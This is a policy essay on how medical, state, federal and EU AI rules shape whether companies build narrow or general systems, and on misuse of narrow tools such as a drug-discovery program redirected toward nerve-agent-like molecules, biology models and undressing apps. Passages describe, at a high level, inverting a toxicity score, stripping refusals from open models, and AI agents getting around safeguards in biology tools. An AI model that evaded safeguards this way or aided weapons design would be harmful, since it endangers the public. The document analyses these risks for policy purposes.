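Suzanne Levy Friedman, a partner at the law firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". She said their makers are focusing on administrative work or on following up on established guidelines until the FDA explains what it will require, because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig". In 2024, the glucose-sensor company Dexcom added a generative AI feature that gives users personalised wellness advice, and said the feature needed no premarket submission.

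According to Levy Friedman, the rule changed what companies built, not just what they called a medical device, though this is one lawyer's impression of the market and not a count of products. The shift from medical tasks to office tasks did not necessarily make the systems narrower, because a program that handles a clinic's paperwork can run on the same general model as one that diagnoses. The rule apparently changed very little for the chatbots, whose makers could give up medical claims and still have a large market.

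### An AI that prescribes from a short list

A Utah state office can waive parts of state law for a company that wants to test an AI product. One such test, a one-year pilot with Nolla Health, began on 5 October 2026. The company's app prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. Its starting price is $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

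An adult patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. Within about 15 minutes, the app produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. The company says the system can only choose among preapproved treatments (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The system doesn't cover severe acne. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's medical adviser, said in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company's clinicians handle any drug that isn't applied to the skin.

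Physician review loosens in three stages. This is the company's own description, from ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026):

| Stage | Patients | Minimum length | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | 4 weeks | Two physicians approve each prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | 8 weeks | A physician checks every case afterwards, at least weekly |
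| 3 | Later patients | Not stated | A physician checks a 10% sample each month, and every escalation or side effect |

ASCO AI in Oncology gives slightly different terms: one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and weekly samples in the third. To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

Targets like these are possible because the list of treatments is short enough for a physician to mark each prescription as right or wrong. They are still fairly weak tests. If none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could be as high as 3%, and after 600 patients without one it could still be 0.5%. That may be good enough for skin creams that have been used for decades, but not for birth control, which Nolla is exploring. Some contraceptive pills cause dangerous blood clots in very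 roughly one user in a thousand each year, so there would probably be none in a trial of 600 people.

The waiver, like the product, is narrow. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla may use it only for services in its proposal, and adding one requires a written amendment signed by all the parties. The agreement isn't an endorsement, and it leaves federal law in place. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked in ASCO AI in Oncology whether the app is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed FDA review before the pilot started.

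A limited task does not guarantee an easy reception either. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in April the state's medical licensing board called for the immediate suspension of Utah's earlier pilot, even though it only renews existing prescriptions. Members of the board took part in developing the Nolla pilot.

### Are bounded tasks easier to test?

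The general argument for narrow tools comes from work on policing. Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that building a narrow tool forces a developer to do most of the safety work. The developer must define the task and collect examples with known answers, so the error rate can be measured and an auditor can compare errors across ethnic groups or ages. The tool's output is a score or a label, so the person using it knows what the machine contributed and what is left to decide. Because many organisations use tools for the same task, what one learns helps the others.

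Relins and Birks argue that a general model that summarises a case file offers none of this. Every sentence in the summary can be true, and the summary can still mislead by leaving something out. To find the omission, an officer would have to read the file, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. They therefore want public bodies to prefer a narrow tool wherever one is feasible, and police forces to pause operational use of general models until someone has worked out how to evaluate them.

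They don't claim that narrow tools are safe, and they point to the poor record of some in criminal justice. Medicine is a harder test because its narrow tools have clear right answers and a regulator, and the results are not very good. In *How medical AI devices are evaluated*, Wu and colleagues (2021) reviewed 130 FDA-authorised devices and found that 126 had only retrospective studies, which use data collected in the past. Of the 130 devices, 93 had no public report of testing at more than one site.

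Testing at several sites matters because a tool can perform worse at hospitals it wasn't trained on. Zech and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays, and in three of five comparisons the networks did significantly worse on X-rays from other hospitals. The networks could also identify almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from. Pneumonia was far more common at one than at another, so a network could score well partly by identifying the hospital. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used sepsis prediction program, which had no FDA clearance, on patients at a Michigan hospital. It missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, despite raising alerts for 18% of all admitted patients.

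These studies are several years old, and newer devices may be better. But the studies undermine one step of the argument, the claim that findings about a narrow tool carry over from one place to another. Even though the task was the same, scanners, patients and staff habits differed between hospitals. The rest of the argument is stronger. Because each patient either developed sepsis or didn't, researchers could show that the sepsis program failed. A similar study of a chatbot's medical advice would first have had to settle what counts as good advice. A bounded task can be tested, but approval has often not required thorough testing. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at NYU, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working, and that this is "not always happening".

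Relins and Birks also insist that a system built on a general model counts as general, however narrow the product looks. That seems right for UpDoc's conversation, where the language model might misinterpret what a patient reports, but too strict for its dose, which ordinary software calculates. And if an app can only choose from a short list of creams, anyone can measure how often it chooses badly, whatever model it uses. Narrow tools are testable largely because their output is limited, and a general model's output can be limited too. But the tests go out of date more easily, because the supplier may change the model.

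The FDA is leaning toward judging the product. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on generative AI devices, which Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes. Since nobody can test an open-ended device on every possible input, the FDA suggests a process somewhat like how doctors are assessed, with standard tests of knowledge and safety, then trials in increasingly realistic settings, then monitoring in use. One test would check whether the device stays within its scope when a user tries to lead it outside. The amount of evidence required would depend on how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do, so advice on poison ivy would need less evidence than advice on chest pain, even from the same model.

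The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, but its business is getting such products cleared. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* cautions that the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* makes plain that none of this is policy yet, and Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the agency has hundreds of comments to work through. If the FDA adopts this approach, a broad device would need more tests than a narrow one but would have a route to approval. A company with a capable general model would then have less reason to restrict it to one kind of scan.

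## American laws and proposals aimed at the most general or powerful systems

Some American lawmakers have targeted large models directly, whatever their use, whereas the FDA judges a medical product by the use its maker claims for it. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. It covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and at least $100 million to train. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, it also covered versions that another company had spent at least $10 million developing or modifying.

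Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, argued that smaller, specialised models might be "equally or even more dangerous" than those the bill covered, so it could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, without considering where a system was used, whether it made critical decisions or whether it handled sensitive data.

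The first objection contradicts Bengio, who had told the Canadian committee seven months earlier that a specialised model is much more innocuous. Newsom gave no example of a dangerous specialised model, though a drug-discovery model and "undressing" apps have since become the standard examples. Even if he was right, large models wouldn't necessarily need fewer precautions. A legislature could keep the rules for large models and add rules for the dangerous small ones.

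SB 1047 would have been a poor way to encourage narrow systems because it covered models based on the computing power and cost of training them, regardless of how general they were. A weather model trained at the same scale as a covered chatbot would have had the same duties.

### Reasons to stay small

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same figure of 10^26 FLOP. Unlike SB 1047, it covers only "foundation models", which it defines as models trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. On paper, then, California now exempts narrow models of any size. The heaviest duties fall on developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Some invented companies show how the two tests combine:

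| Company | Duties under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| General model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, revenue of $5 billion | All, including a published safety framework |
| The same model, revenue of $200 million | Transparency reports and incident reports, but no framework |
| General model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, revenue of $5 billion | None |
| Weather model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, revenue of $5 billion | None |
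| Legal assistant that a small firm fine-tuned from another company's model | None |

Only the first two companies have any reason to switch to narrow systems. They could avoid the law's duties by building something like the weather model, but training a somewhat smaller general model would also work and would usually lose them far fewer customers. The owner of the legal assistant has no duties to avoid, nor does anyone else who trains on a modest budget. The Future Society put the investment needed for a 10^26 model at about €2 billion in 2023, so the law does not impose duties on the small firms that are most likely to be undecided between a general product and a specialised one.

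The revenue test also gives a company a weak reason to keep its revenue below the threshold. Suppose the extra duties cost $3 million a year and the company keeps 20 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit. It then needs $15 million of additional revenue to cover that cost. A company that expects to end the year $5 million over the threshold might delay a few contracts until January, while one that expects to be $50 million over will pay for the extra duties.

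New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also applies to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). A first violation can cost up to $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company with $500 million. Illinois's SB 315 is similar and takes effect on the same day. From 2028 it will also require an annual independent audit, which the other two laws do not (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The audit is probably the most expensive duty in any of the three laws, but even at $5 million a year, which is a high guess, it would take 1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered.

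Developers also cannot easily avoid these laws by moving. Newsom counted 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies in California, and few of them could do without customers in all three states. They therefore have good reason to comply and keep building general models.

### A proposal that grades breadth directly

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, wants a law that changes what companies build. In the essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the danger comes from combining three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. He reads "AGI" as *autonomous* general intelligence, and wants society to refuse to build it while continuing to build powerful tools that lack at least one of the three. The requirements grow with the number of properties in which a system is strong:

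| Strong in | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing |
| One property | Nothing | Depends on risk and use |
| Two properties | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| All three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case with much stronger guarantees, including that people can control the system and switch it off |

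A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk stays below some agreed level. Aguirre also proposes a hard cap on computing power above all four tiers, at 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 operations per second for running a model. Nobody could exceed the cap until governments agreed internationally to raise it.

Liability would follow the same pattern. A developer of a system strong in all three properties would face strict liability, which means paying for harm the system causes even if the developer was not careless. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could recover the full amount from any one of the companies responsible. Developers of narrow, weak or passive systems would get safe harbours and stay under the ordinary rule, which requires a victim to show fault.

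An advantage of strict liability over a filing fee or an audit is that its cost grows with the damage a system might do. Suppose a general agent would earn its maker $500 million a year more than a narrow tool, but has a 2% chance each year of causing $50 billion of harm. The expected liability is $1 billion a year, twice the extra profit, so the company should build the narrow tool. But a company worth $10 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $200 million a year, and it builds the agent. This is a familiar weakness of liability for very large accidents, and a good reason not to rely on it without some kind of licensing.

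The scheme also gives a developer three ways to qualify for lighter rules, and only one of them is to make the system narrower. The maker of a general office agent could keep the general model and remove its ability to act alone. That requires almost no new training, and it is arguably what Aguirre wants, since he objects to the combination of traits rather than to breadth by itself. His proposal would therefore probably produce many passive general assistants along with some narrow tools. A regulator would also need a way to measure "strong". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's ratings show that this is possible, but the difference between a 2 and a 3 would be worth a great deal of money, and companies would fight over it.

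### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much blunter bill on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines as any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

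Only the first definition depends on breadth. The second would cover a narrow system that could somehow disempower humanity, however little else it could do. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an earlier one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, set a lower threshold for the first definition, covering systems that match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. It also included any system that "can easily be modified" to do so. Under that wording, a company couldn't put a superintelligent model inside a single-purpose product and call the result narrow, because removing the product's restrictions is an easy modification.

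The bill would also pause work on advanced AI, which its section-by-section summary defines as systems trained with 10^25 operations or more. The EU uses the same number as its upper threshold but applies it only to general-purpose models, and Stan mentions no such condition. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

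A pause affects the developer's inequality differently from the state laws. A developer that can't sell a general model loses all the profit from it, possibly for years, rather than just paying for paperwork. That loss might be enough to change what even the biggest companies build. But the cheapest way to stay in business would again be to train a smaller general model, for example at 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

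A second test in the bill makes that escape less certain. It would ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any one of six listed traits that could lead to superintelligence. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even internally. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the first trait as the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include getting around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call also lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions.

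These traits describe abilities, and a narrow system can have them too. A drug-discovery model might help someone design a chemical weapon. An agent that only improves other AI models is highly specialised, yet it has the first trait by design. A poker program that bluffs arguably deceives humans. The sponsors' one-page summary contains no exemption for narrow systems. Casar told reporters that the bill wouldn't pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs, but whether it would pause a medical tool depends on the tool's size and the six traits, not on how few things the tool does.

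Developers therefore have an incentive to remove particular abilities. They could try to do that by building a narrow system, or by keeping a general model and removing its skill at hacking and weapons design. The experiments on removing abilities from general models are direct evidence about which is easier.

Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill would outlaw products already in use. Its best evidence is the sponsors' own statement, in a press release, that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers, which are two of the listed traits. The magazine also cites an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic's models were recently improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research. The clause covers systems that merely automate research, which the leading models already do by the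 sponsors' description, so it could apply even if that speedup doesn't count as "greatly" accelerating research. The wording matters because the penalties reach 20 years in prison in some cases and apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

Sanders and Casar might reply that the bill is meant to catch current frontier models. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people shouldn't be playing such games. Others who worry about superintelligence were less supportive. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but said that "a more measured approach is necessary". The technology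 think tank ITIF (2026) rejected the idea before the bill's text came out, arguing that more capable systems could speed up medicine and science and lower costs for families. That objection is much weaker if specialised tools can deliver most of those benefits.

The bill has little chance in the present Congress. In November, Casar said that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI, should be a priority for the next Congress and might attract some Republicans. Such a ban would depend even less on how general a system is. It would allow a general chatbot that was useless for AI research but stop a specialised AI research agent.

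### Should the law target models or uses?

All these measures target the model or its abilities. Wang and colleagues think that is usually a mistake, because generality is a poor target for regulation. Tools for hiring, credit scoring and tenant screening all help someone make a decision about a person, so they raise similar worries about fairness and transparency, and one law can deal with all of them. A general model can screen tenants, but it can also write children's stories, draft contracts and produce code. Worries about the stories, such as unsuitable content, are unrelated to worries about the code, such as security holes.

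These uses share only technical facts about the model, such as its size and training compute, which legislators like because they are easy to measure. Wang and colleagues consider these facts poor proxies for most harms and conclude that laws aimed at general models tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". They recommend that laws target uses and impacts, and rely on technical proxies sparingly.

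They also find bills that confuse the two kinds of AI. The New York bill that became the RAISE Act described AI as a system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions. That description suggests a tool like credit scoring, but the bill's provisions on the theft of model weights were clearly about generative models. New Mexico's HB 60 had the opposite problem, because it called for developers to disclose the "factors in the data" behind an output. The maker of a tenant-screening tool can do this, but the maker of a chatbot can't.

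A law that regulated only uses would remove almost all of the push toward narrow systems. Someone selling a hiring tool would have the same duties whether it ran on a general model or a narrow one, as under the EU's high-risk rules. Wang and colleagues don't see this as a drawback, because they want to reduce harm, not change the mix of products. Newsom's complaint about basic functions also supports regulating uses.

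The usual reply is that nobody can list a general model's uses in advance. Bengio made much the same point to the Canadian committee. People ask chatbots about their symptoms, for example, though no one reviews chatbots as medical devices. The blogger thezvi also argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that if companies can develop a system unsafely and the law only restricts what people may do with it, no one can enforce the restriction on users, "let alone on the systems themselves".

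That reply seems right for deliberate misuse. A landlord who screens tenants can be identified and has a reputation to protect, and a regulator can inspect the software. A person who wants help with a nerve agent won't register that use, so the only companies a regulator can impose requirements on beforehand are the model's developer and the company that offers access to it. For ordinary harms, such as those from a biased hiring tool, the argument for regulating uses is at least as good, because the employer knows what the tool is for and the developer of the underlying model may not.

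Wang and colleagues' own arguments pose a problem for the view that generality doesn't matter to the law. They argue that general models are hard to evaluate, since good benchmark results are weak evidence of performance on any particular task, and that a general model fine-tuned for one prediction task is still a general model. A regulator that looks only at hiring tools would therefore still find some much harder to check than others, because they are built on general models. The paper's third recommendation, that regulators consider the whole chain of companies and constraints behind a use, partly addresses this problem, since the chain would include the model's maker.

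### What happens when a rule binds only one company in the chain

Laufer and colleagues study that chain as a game. First, the regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the maker of a general model (the "generalist"), the company that adapts it (the "specialist") or both. The companies then bargain over how to split the revenue. Next, the generalist invests in the model, and then the specialist adds its own investment. If either company walks away, both earn nothing.

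In the simplest version, safety is a single number. Call the general model's safety g and the finished product's safety f. Revenue is r for each unit of f, and the generalist gets a share δ of it. Each company's costs grow with the square of the safety it adds, at rates c and k:

generalist's profit = δrf − cg²

specialist's profit = (1 − δ)rf − k(f − g)²

This example uses invented numbers and leaves out bargaining by fixing the revenue split. Let r = 2, δ = ½ and c = k = 1. The generalist's profit is f − g², and the specialist's is f − (f − g)². With no rule, the specialist adds 0.5 to the product's safety, since extra safety beyond that point costs more than it earns. The generalist provides 0.5 for the same reason, so the product's safety is 1.0 and each company earns 0.75.

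Now the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.9, which is less than it had already. If the generalist provides nothing, the specialist must supply all 0.9 alone. That costs 0.81 out of revenue of 0.9, so the specialist still makes a small profit and stays in business. The generalist earns 0.9 instead of 0.75 and has no reason to go back. The same arithmetic gives the other rows:

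| Minimum for generalist | Minimum for specialist | General model's safety | Product's safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| None | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| None | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| 0.6 | None | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The second row shows the backfiring effect. A strict enough minimum for the specialist raises safety, as the third row shows, but the generalist takes nearly all the profit. With suitable minimums for both, the product is safer than with no rule and both companies earn more, because each wants the other to invest more in safety and the rule lets each count on the other to do so. Laufer and colleagues prove that the backfiring effect occurs under fairly general conditions, as long as, without a rule, the generalist would invest something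 in safety and the specialist would make a profit.

The paper doesn't address which kind of model companies would choose to build, but its profit figures bear on that question. In the example, a weak rule on specialists alone cuts the specialist's profit by almost 90% and raises the generalist's, so a company free to choose between the two roles would prefer to make the general model. A rule on the generalist alone slightly favors the specialist, which earns 0.85 against the generalist's 0.74. That is a small push of the kind Bengio described. But every specialist in this game depends on a generalist and earns nothing if the generalist leaves, so the push would be toward products built on general models. The game doesn't include companies that train narrow models from scratch.

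American law has elements of both one-sided regimes. The FDA regulates the company that sells a medical device, but the developer of the underlying general model may have no duties under device law. The state laws do the reverse and bind the largest model makers, although publishing a safety framework falls short of meeting a minimum level of safety. The medical case looks closer to the dangerous second row if the FDA's demands are weak and the model's developer was already investing in medical safety.

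The game assumes that safer products earn more, so it fits some risks better than others. This assumption is plausible for wrong diagnoses, since hospitals will pay to avoid them. It is much less plausible for a model's ability to help with a biological weapon, because a hospital loses nothing if the developer neglects that risk, and the developer would have had little commercial reason to invest in reducing it.

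## A drug-discovery model and "undressing" apps: misuse of narrow tools

A program for finding medicines that ran on an ordinary computer is the usual counterexample to the assumption that the worst misuse needs a broad and powerful system. Laws aimed at the largest models rest on that assumption, and the program is probably the best support for Newsom's objection to one such bill, SB 1047.

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, uses AI to look for treatments for rare and infectious diseases. The organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited it to speak about how someone might misuse such software. The company's scientists admitted that the idea "had never previously struck us". Two of them, Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins, tested the idea and published the result in 2022 with two arms-control specialists, Filippa Lentzos and Cédric Invernizzi.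 The figures here come from the part of their paper that Ekins reproduced in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*.

The company's program generates molecules and scores them. A molecule normally gains points for a predicted effect on a disease and loses points for predicted toxicity. Urbina and colleagues changed the scoring so that predicted toxicity added points too. In less than six hours, the program generated 40,000 molecules that met their cut-off. Among them were the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons, and many new molecules with a higher predicted toxicity than any publicly known agent. The appearance of VX is less surprising than it sounds, because the team had aimed the search at compounds like it.

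This program is about as narrow as a useful AI system can be. It can't write an email, let alone plan an attack. But a company that wants safe medicines needs software that can recognise poisons, and the same ability lets a user search for them. Removing that ability would make the program worse at finding safe medicines.

### What the experiment left open

Nobody made or tested any of the 40,000 molecules. Urbina and Ekins were uneasy enough about the list that they didn't even narrow it down by computer, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. The toxicity figures are predictions, and some are presumably wrong. The review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* rightly says that the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect such a program but didn't show that the new molecules are poisonous.

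Making a nerve agent takes ingredients, equipment and a chemist who can do the work without being poisoned, and the program supplies none of these. A long list of candidates may not help much, because a laboratory that could make and test one molecule a day would need about 110 years to get through 40,000. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past programmes had repeatedly found that what seems possible in theory may not work in practice. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University thought that the speed of the search could still help someone develop a weapon faster.

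In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) makes the simpler objection that the world already has enough chemical warfare agents, so someone who wants to poison people doesn't need a new one. This seems right for most attackers, so the experiment is fairly weak evidence about the danger of chemical attacks. It is much stronger evidence that training a model for one good purpose doesn't prevent people from using it for a bad one.

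Urbina and colleagues suggested controlling access, for example with a waiting list that checks users' credentials or an online service that limits what anyone can request. Both depend on the developer keeping the model on its own computers, which many developers in biology don't do.

### Specialised biology models

Biological AI models, which learn from data such as genetic sequences and protein structures, have the same problem as the drug program. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* points out that a model that designs antibodies to bind to a flu virus could also help someone make a virus bind better to human cells.

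The research institute RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 of the most advanced AI biological tools for abilities that someone could misuse. They rated 13 Red, meaning high concern, and 15 Amber, meaning that each needs a closer look, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. The other 29 needed no immediate action. The 57 came from a collection of 1,131 tools from 76 countries, according to *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026). Most tools in the collection are less advanced, so the share that is worrying is probably lower. But more than 60% of the Red tools, or at least eight of the 13, are open source, and a developer can't recall software that people have already downloaded.

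Safeguards are rare. The research group Epoch AI collected 1,196 models relevant to biology, released since September 2024, for Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*. It included leading general-purpose language models, and the contrast between the two kinds is striking:

| Models in Epoch AI's database | Share with any documented safeguard |
|---|---|
| All models | 3.2% |
| Leading language models | 95% |
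| All other models | 1.4% |

Only 2.5% of the models had a documented risk assessment from before release, and language models made up most of those too.

The 1.4% figure sounds worse than it is, because many of these models do nothing dangerous and need no safeguard. It also says nothing about quality. Some developers leave dangerous viruses out of the training data, but if they then publish the model, a user can fine-tune it on the missing data and recover the ability. (Developers have tried removing biological knowledge from general language models as well.)

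Still, most of the safeguards here are on the broad models. Large companies make these models and run them on their own servers, where they can filter requests and ban users. Universities produce most of the specialised models and usually publish them alongside a paper. A law that shifted development from these companies to universities would take it away from the organisations that currently take precautions.

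### Whether the thresholds catch them

Training compute for the biology models in Epoch AI's database, where anyone has reported it, ranges from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP. That is below almost every threshold in the laws and bills on powerful models. Take a hypothetical protein-design model at the very top of the range, trained with 10^24 FLOP:

| Rule | Would it cover the model? |
|---|---|
| EU, lower tier | Normally no. It has ten times the compute required, but it generates proteins instead of language, images or video |
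| EU, upper tier | No, unless it counts as general-purpose in the first place |
| California's SB 53 | No. It has a hundredth of the compute required |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Not by compute, but possibly because it could help someone design a biological weapon |

Designing proteins is a single narrow task, so the EU's generality test excludes, as intended, models built only for that. This exclusion is a problem, and protein design isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses either.

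A government could set a lower threshold just for biology, as President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI did before President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The order required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of its general threshold. Even the lower threshold would have missed most of the models whose compute is known to be near the bottom of Epoch AI's range. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* calls it an open question how well compute tracks risk in this field. Epoch AI thinks the supply of good data limits progress in biology more than computing power does, which would make compute a poor guide to risk.

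Lawmakers can also regulate the step where a design becomes a physical thing. In February 2026 two US senators, Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, introduced a bill that would require companies that make custom DNA to screen orders and check who their customers are (NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026)). Such a rule applies equally to designs from a specialised model, a general one or a human expert, so it wouldn't push developers toward either kind of model. But screening compares orders with known dangerous sequences, so it may miss a new AI design that doesn't resemble any of them closely enough.

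### Language models as operators

Using a specialised biology tool has traditionally required expertise in both biology and programming, which kept beginners out. General language models may be reducing the expertise needed.

In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven leading language models working as agents. Many of the models answered about 80% of questions correctly when asked which tool performs a given function. All seven did worse when the question described a realistic project and they had to work out what kind of tool it needed. The researchers then had the agents operate two real tools, one that designs proteins and one that predicts whether a virus can evade the immune system. Most agents did some of the work, but not consistently, and mishandling data was a common reason for failure.

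Adding more biological detail to the instructions didn't reliably help, so even an expert might struggle to guide an agent through the task. The closed models also refused many of the riskier requests, or a filter blocked them. Someone who downloads an open model and removes its refusals doesn't face these barriers.

Other tests give similar results. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* compared agents with PhD biologists who had some coding experience. The leading models matched or beat the biologists on well-documented technical procedures, had mixed results on tasks that needed creativity, and couldn't automate the whole process. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) describes a randomised trial, run by a group called Active Site, of how much language models from mid-2025 helped novices in biology. The benefit in physical laboratory work seems marginal so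 far, mainly because beginners can't use the equipment and don't notice when the model is wrong. But models have improved a lot since mid-2025, and a beginner's lack of skill with the equipment matters less if an automated laboratory does the work.

So current language models can probably get a novice started with a specialised tool, but there is little evidence that they can help one go on to make a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, expects that gap to narrow. Its *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that agents could lower the expertise needed to use existing tools and help experts design more dangerous things than they could before. It adds that agents may get around safeguards built into a biology tool, or help a user rebuild abilities that a developer left out. The forum's members make general models, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the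 danger of using their products with other developers' tools.

This gives some support to Bengio's side of the argument, because specialised biology tools would stay harder for amateurs to use if there were fewer capable general agents. But a rule would help in this way only if it reduced the number of these agents, and the EU and state laws have given developers little reason to stop making them. Replacing general models with more specialised biology tools could make things worse if general agents remain available.

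### Apps that undress people

"Undressing" apps are already causing harm, while a chemical weapon made with AI is still hypothetical. The apps turn an ordinary photograph of a clothed person into a realistic fake nude.

DeepNude, an early undressing app, appeared in 2019. One anonymous person built it on a small budget, training it on about 10,000 photographs of naked women. This training made it a narrow system, and it worked only on pictures of women. The creator withdrew it within days of the first press coverage, but copies survived. Later apps mostly run on open general-purpose image generators, fine-tuned or restricted to this one job. Using these generators improved the pictures and made the apps easier to build.

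In September 2023, 34 websites offering such images had more than 24 million visitors, according to the research company Graphika. The city attorney of San Francisco sued the operators of 16 sites in August 2024 and counted 200 million visits to them in the first half of that year. These counts show that the business had a mass audience well before any big AI company was involved, though they cover different sites and don't measure how many images people made or how many victims there were.

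The victims are "overwhelmingly women", according to Michael McNamara, an MEP who co-led the European Parliament's work on the EU ban. Many are schoolgirls. In Almendralejo, a Spanish town of about 30,000 people, more than 20 girls found in 2023 that boys they knew had made and shared fake nudes of them. The boys had taken the photographs from the girls' social media accounts and needed no technical skill to alter them. The images an undressing app produces are harmful in themselves, whereas a molecule designed by the drug-discovery model has to be synthesised before it can hurt anyone.

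### Laws on the images and laws on the tools

Most early laws dealt with the images. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including AI fakes, and gave platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. Britain has made it a crime to create such an image of an adult, even if nobody shares it. These laws apply whether the image came from a single-purpose app or a general model, so they don't affect a developer's choice between the two.

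The Digital Omnibus, the EU law that delayed the high-risk duties, also bans some of the tools. The ban wasn't in the Commission's original proposal, but the Council and the Parliament each added a version in 2026 (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). It applies from 2 December 2026 (Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*), so there is no evidence yet on whether it works.

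The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) forbids companies to sell or offer an AI system in two situations. One is where the system's intended purpose is to make realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent. The other is where users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material out of a system without significant technical changes, and the company hasn't taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Similar rules cover sexual material involving children. In practice:

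| Product | Under the EU ban |
|---|---|
| App for undressing people in photographs, with no check on consent | Illegal |
| General image generator that undresses people on request | Illegal until it has adequate safeguards |
| General image generator with adequate safeguards | Legal |
| Virtual fitting room that shows clothes on a customer | Legal if it exposes nothing intimate |

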